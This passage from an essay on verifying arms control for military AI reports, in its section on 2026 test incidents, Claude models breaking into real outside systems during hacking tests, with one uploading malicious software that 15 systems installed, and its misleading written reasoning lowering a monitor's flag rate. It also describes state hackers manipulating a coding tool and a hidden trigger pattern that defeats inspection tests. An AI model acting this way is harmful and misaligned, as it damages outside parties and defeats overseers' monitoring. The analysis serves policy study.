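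Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that testing can prove that a specific system performs its task lawfully in a specific context. He works for Scale AI, which develops such tests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that people in AI safety have borrowed the language of verification from safety engineering to support claims that nobody can verify. The dispute matters to countries that import weapons. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) notes that African governments depend on suppliers' claims about how AI-enabled weapons identify targets, and calls for independent assessors who can test them.

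### Test incidents in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

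Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task. Its pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

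Reinhold and Reuter were right that software would act in foreign systems without human approval. In this case, however, speed was not the obstacle to human control, because the runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, long enough for somebody to step in. The model also wrote out its reasoning as it went, a form of ad-hoc explanation, but the explanation was misleading. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it had access to this reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it did not. More time to intervene therefore helps only if the explanation is reliable.

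The incidents also support the worry about crises. Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, described them mainly as operational failures in which the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that explanation as too confident. It had complete records and several weeks to study them. A government in a crisis might have less time, and might give its opponent the first explanation in good faith.

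Reinhold and Reuter had counted developers' control over every detail of an artificial network as an advantage, but in these tests the network's boundary failed. Anthropic also suspects that frequent training in simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one. Unauthorised actions can occur even without a wrong connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took such actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

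These incidents were not conflicts between states. The testers had assigned the models a hacking task and left out the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that the models did not try to conceal their actions, coordinate with each other or pursue goals beyond the task, but this is the company's own assessment, and the independent evaluator METR had yet to investigate. No government mistook the intrusions for an attack or retaliated, so they provide no evidence about escalation. They are also a poor test of whether intrusions can be traced to their source, because Anthropic had the records and disclosed the incidents itself.

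In a 2025 case closer to the chapter's concerns, Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to break into about thirty targets, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic published no technical traces that would have let outsiders check who was responsible.

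## Reinhold's proposal for verifiable limits on military AI

The last chapter of the book, Reinhold's "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", is about limiting AI itself. Although software is easy to copy and hard to count, Reinhold argues that states can do more than declare how they intend to use it. He proposes what he calls hard arms control, which sets limits that inspectors can measure and verify instead of relying on declarations and voluntary openness. He thinks confidence-building measures are not enough on their own because they don't limit the weapons themselves.

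CSET had already published ideas for checking compliance with AI agreements in February 2021. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), whose article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* shares its title with Reinhold's chapter, consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit some uses if they can verify compliance.

### Four control points

Reinhold identifies four places in the making and use of an AI system where a treaty could set a limit: the training data, the classifiers, the model and the effector. He uses "classifier" to mean the representation of what a system learns to recognise, although the word usually means the trained system itself. The effector is the part of a weapon that does the damage and that an AI system may control.

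For a drone that hunts tanks, for example, a treaty might set limits like these:

| Control point | Possible limit | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No labelled pictures of people | The whole data set, and evidence that the developers used no other |
| Classifiers | Categories for military vehicles only | The list of categories, and tests for hidden ones |
| Model | No further learning after approval | The file on the drone and its digital seal |
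| Effector | No connection between the software and the warhead's trigger | The drone's wiring |

A limit on training data takes effect before the weapon exists, but a developer can easily evade it by keeping a second data set on another computer. Of the four limits in the table, the one on the effector is the closest to older arms control because it applies to a physical object. An update can remove an approval requirement that exists only in software, but someone who wants to reconnect a trigger has to work on every drone.

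### Power, cooling and staff

Reinhold also borrows some measures from his work on cyber arms control. Inspectors could measure a computing centre's electricity use, cooling, bandwidth, network connections and staff without reading any code. A large centre needs a lot of power and cooling. Its connections limit how much data it can move, and the number of employees gives some idea of the size of the operation.

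How much they would learn depends on the size of the model. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is the scale of today's leading models, would then occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000

The chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a sizeable town, and a state would find that hard to hide. But a small image recogniser that takes 10¹⁹ operations to train would need only one chip for seven hours. An inspector with a power meter would not notice the training, even though a drone could use the recogniser to find tanks.

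Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement that would reveal an AI's harmful behaviour in advance. A power reading is also a physical measurement, but it shows only how hard a computer is working, without identifying the task.

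### Export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Chapter 14, by Kolja Brockmann, examines what existing export controls cover and what future ones might add. Governments already operate export controls, but these are weaker than the limits Reinhold wants because they restrict what companies can send abroad and not what a state builds for itself.

The main international framework for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states have joined since its founding in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Its members meet in Vienna and agree by consensus on lists of items, which each government then applies through its own licensing system. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, describe the arrangement as an informal group. Its decisions bind members politically, and it has no inspectorate. Consensus is difficult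 because Russia is a member, and any agreement would still leave out China, one of the two leading AI powers, which is not.

In his 2026 piece for SIPRI, Brockmann explains how the lists apply to AI. They cover software if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They also cover technology, which can include training data and models, if a listed item requires it to reach the controlled performance. A recogniser built for a particular guided weapon could meet these tests, but a basic learning algorithm usually would not because it has too many other uses. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, including most models that anybody can download. Catch-all rules can still apply to unlisted items if the buyer wants them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

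Brockmann thinks regulators benefit when arms producers collect and label their own training data, as many do, because the more work they put into a data set, the easier it is to tell what the data is for. This supports Reinhold's choice of training data as a control point, at least for specialised systems. Enforcement is harder, since a company can send a model abroad without physically shipping anything, and authorities need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Brockmann suggests that governments specify more clearly which uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and add specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists.

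### Retraining a clean model

The hardest part of Reinhold's proposal is checking the model. Among other ideas, he suggests that inspectors train a clean model on the data a state has declared and compare its outputs with those of the state's own model. If the state secretly added other data, the outputs should sometimes differ. The inspectors need the training program with all its settings, enough computing power to repeat the training, and the full data set, which a state may well refuse to hand over.

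Two training runs rarely produce the same model, even when nobody cheats. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Inspectors can use the same weights and order, but chips that work in parallel may still add up numbers in a different order. Because computers round their results, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and such differences can grow over many steps.

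The inspectors therefore have to decide how much disagreement is normal. Suppose honest models disagree on 2 per cent of pictures. In a test with 10,000 pictures, the inspectors would expect about 200 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 14. A secret behaviour that affects one picture in 200 would add about 50 disagreements, which the inspectors would notice, but one that affects one picture in 10,000 would add only a single disagreement, which they would miss. The disagreement rate would also vary between training runs, so the inspectors would have to train several clean models to find its normal range. This is practical for a tank recogniser, but for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, each repetition would occupy 32,000 chips for three months.

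### Trigger tests and the tank example

Inspectors could also show a system a set of inputs chosen to trigger the forbidden behaviour. They would need only the running system and a good set of tests, not the training data or the weights. Reinhold's example involves tanks. Suppose a treaty forbids a weapon from selecting tanks as targets without human approval. The inspectors present 3,000 representative scenes with tanks, and the weapon never breaks the rule.

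If inspectors run 3,000 tests and find no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1 per cent, as in weapons testing. If the armed forces then use the weapon 100,000 times, that result is still compatible with about 100 violations. The inspectors would need about 300,000 tests without a violation to reduce that number to one.

This calculation depends heavily on how representative the tests are. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A weapon that passes its tests in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, even if its developers included tropical scenes in the training data. Inspectors who test a weapon in one landscape therefore learn little about how it will perform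 in others.

Deliberate cheating is a bigger problem, because the bound of 0.1 per cent holds only if nobody controls when the violations happen. A developer could train the system to behave lawfully unless a particular pattern appears in the picture. If one scene in a million contains the pattern by chance, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. In a war, the owner could supply the pattern every time.

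Technical analysis cannot settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. War on the Rocks describes the test-ban talks of 1963, in which the number of inspections each side proposed reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept. The two sides failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### Looking inside, and letting AI inspect AI

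Inspectors might use explainable AI to find what tests miss, because it could show them what a system responds to. They would need access to the weights and a method that both sides trust. Reinhold has become more sceptical of this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), a paper for a network of European think tanks, Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues write that such methods reduce a system's performance and cannot explain as much as a person's account of a decision. Fujimoto and Benz likewise find that research on the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

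Progress since then has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that his team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, a goal that proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and the company already bases some of its monitors on this technique. However, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Inspectors in a foreign military laboratory would be in a much worse position than Anthropic, which has full access to its own models and no reason to deceive itself.

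Reinhold also suggests distinguishing AI from fixed rules by its errors. This would help if a treaty restricted learned systems but allowed older automatic ones, such as the Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Harpy as predictable, unlike learned systems, which can fail after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. Inspectors could vary the inputs slightly and look for such failures. However, they would have to observe enough failures to judge, and a good model makes few mistakes. A poor sensor can also make a rule-based weapon look erratic, and many weapons combine learned components with fixed rules.

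Finally, an AI system could carry out the inspections. As in the cyber chapter's sealed inspection model, it could examine secret material and reveal only a verdict. It would need many examples of permitted and forbidden models to learn the difference. No state will hand over examples of its own violations, so the inspectors would have to train the forbidden models themselves. They could train thousands of small models that recognise tanks, but not thousands of large general models.

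### Reinhold's caveats

Reinhold acknowledges weaknesses in his scheme. Most of the technology is dual use, so limits on data or computers would also affect civilian companies. States own unequal amounts of it, so a common limit would burden some much more than others. He also accepts that some cheating would go undetected. This is less damaging than it sounds, since verification is not expected to catch everything, and a cheat would have to hide a second data set, computing centre and team. But it does mean that the scheme suits weapons of which a few illegal copies would not decide a war, which makes software a bad fit.

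### From single-purpose systems to general models

In the chapter, Reinhold expects military AI to consist of systems built for one purpose. Such systems still exist, particularly in drones, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list Defense Llama, an American language model for command and targeting, and ChatBIT, a Chinese one. In the 2025 paper, Reinhold describes foundation models, which a supplier trains in advance and a customer then trains further on its own data. An army that buys one may add only a small data set to the enormous one the supplier used.

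This weakens three of the four control points. The original training data belongs to a company and covers almost everything. A language model has no fixed list of categories, because a user can describe a new one in a sentence. A limit on the model would affect all its civilian users. The fourth control point, the effector, is unaffected because a trigger works the same way whether a small recogniser or a large general model sends the signal.

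The Chinese company Moonshot has since provided a good test of limits on training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. The model probably learned much of the rest from ordinary programming material, which no treaty would ban. Moonshot also acted voluntarily, and outsiders cannot check what it removed. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material.

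### Compute as a proxy

Power and cooling should be more useful for general models, because training them takes so much computation. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that recent progress has come more from better methods than from additional computing power. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow models as capable as those that now need nine times the permitted computation. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would bring more civilian computing centres under inspection.

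backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply there points out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest may have used more. Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan discusses another possible measure, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For a text of N pieces, it is

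L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(piece i | the pieces before it)

and a lower L means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits for it, and not cross one until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Loss is closer to ability than electricity is. But it does not include the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. An inspector would also need the model itself to measure it, whereas a power meter works from outside.

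### Later work on verification

Much of the later research starts with computing centres rather than weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. This approach is close to Reinhold's use of power and cooling, but it targets the most powerful general models.

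Researchers disagree about how far inspectors should go. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recommends that states first agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with protection for secrets. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, considers reporting duties and agreed triggers easier to transfer from older treaties than deep access to systems or training data. Another piece in the series, AMC Insights (2026), proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. States have often failed to demand inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally, and an automatic trigger would not require any state to make the demand.

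Reinhold's scheme has had little visible influence. Nonproliferation eLearning mentions it approvingly. Brockmann's four stages of development resemble it, but he does not name Reinhold. Reinhold's introduction to the 2025 paper describes how developers collect data, train a model and test it, but does not return to the four control points. One of his co-authors, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, comes closer to a concrete limit. She considers it arguable that states should prohibit learning during use, at least in weapons that find and attack targets without further human input. A digital seal could help to verify such a limit on the model.

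### What governments have agreed

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI and see confidence-building measures as the more immediate step. Governments have so far got about as far as such measures. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

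The incident channel could be useful in a crisis like the one Reinhold and Reuter describe, when one government has to explain quickly what its software has done. The promise of human control is the sort of declaration that Reinhold considers insufficient. To turn the promise into hard arms control, the two countries would have to specify which weapons it covers and what an inspector may examine. An obvious place to begin would be the connection between the software and the trigger.
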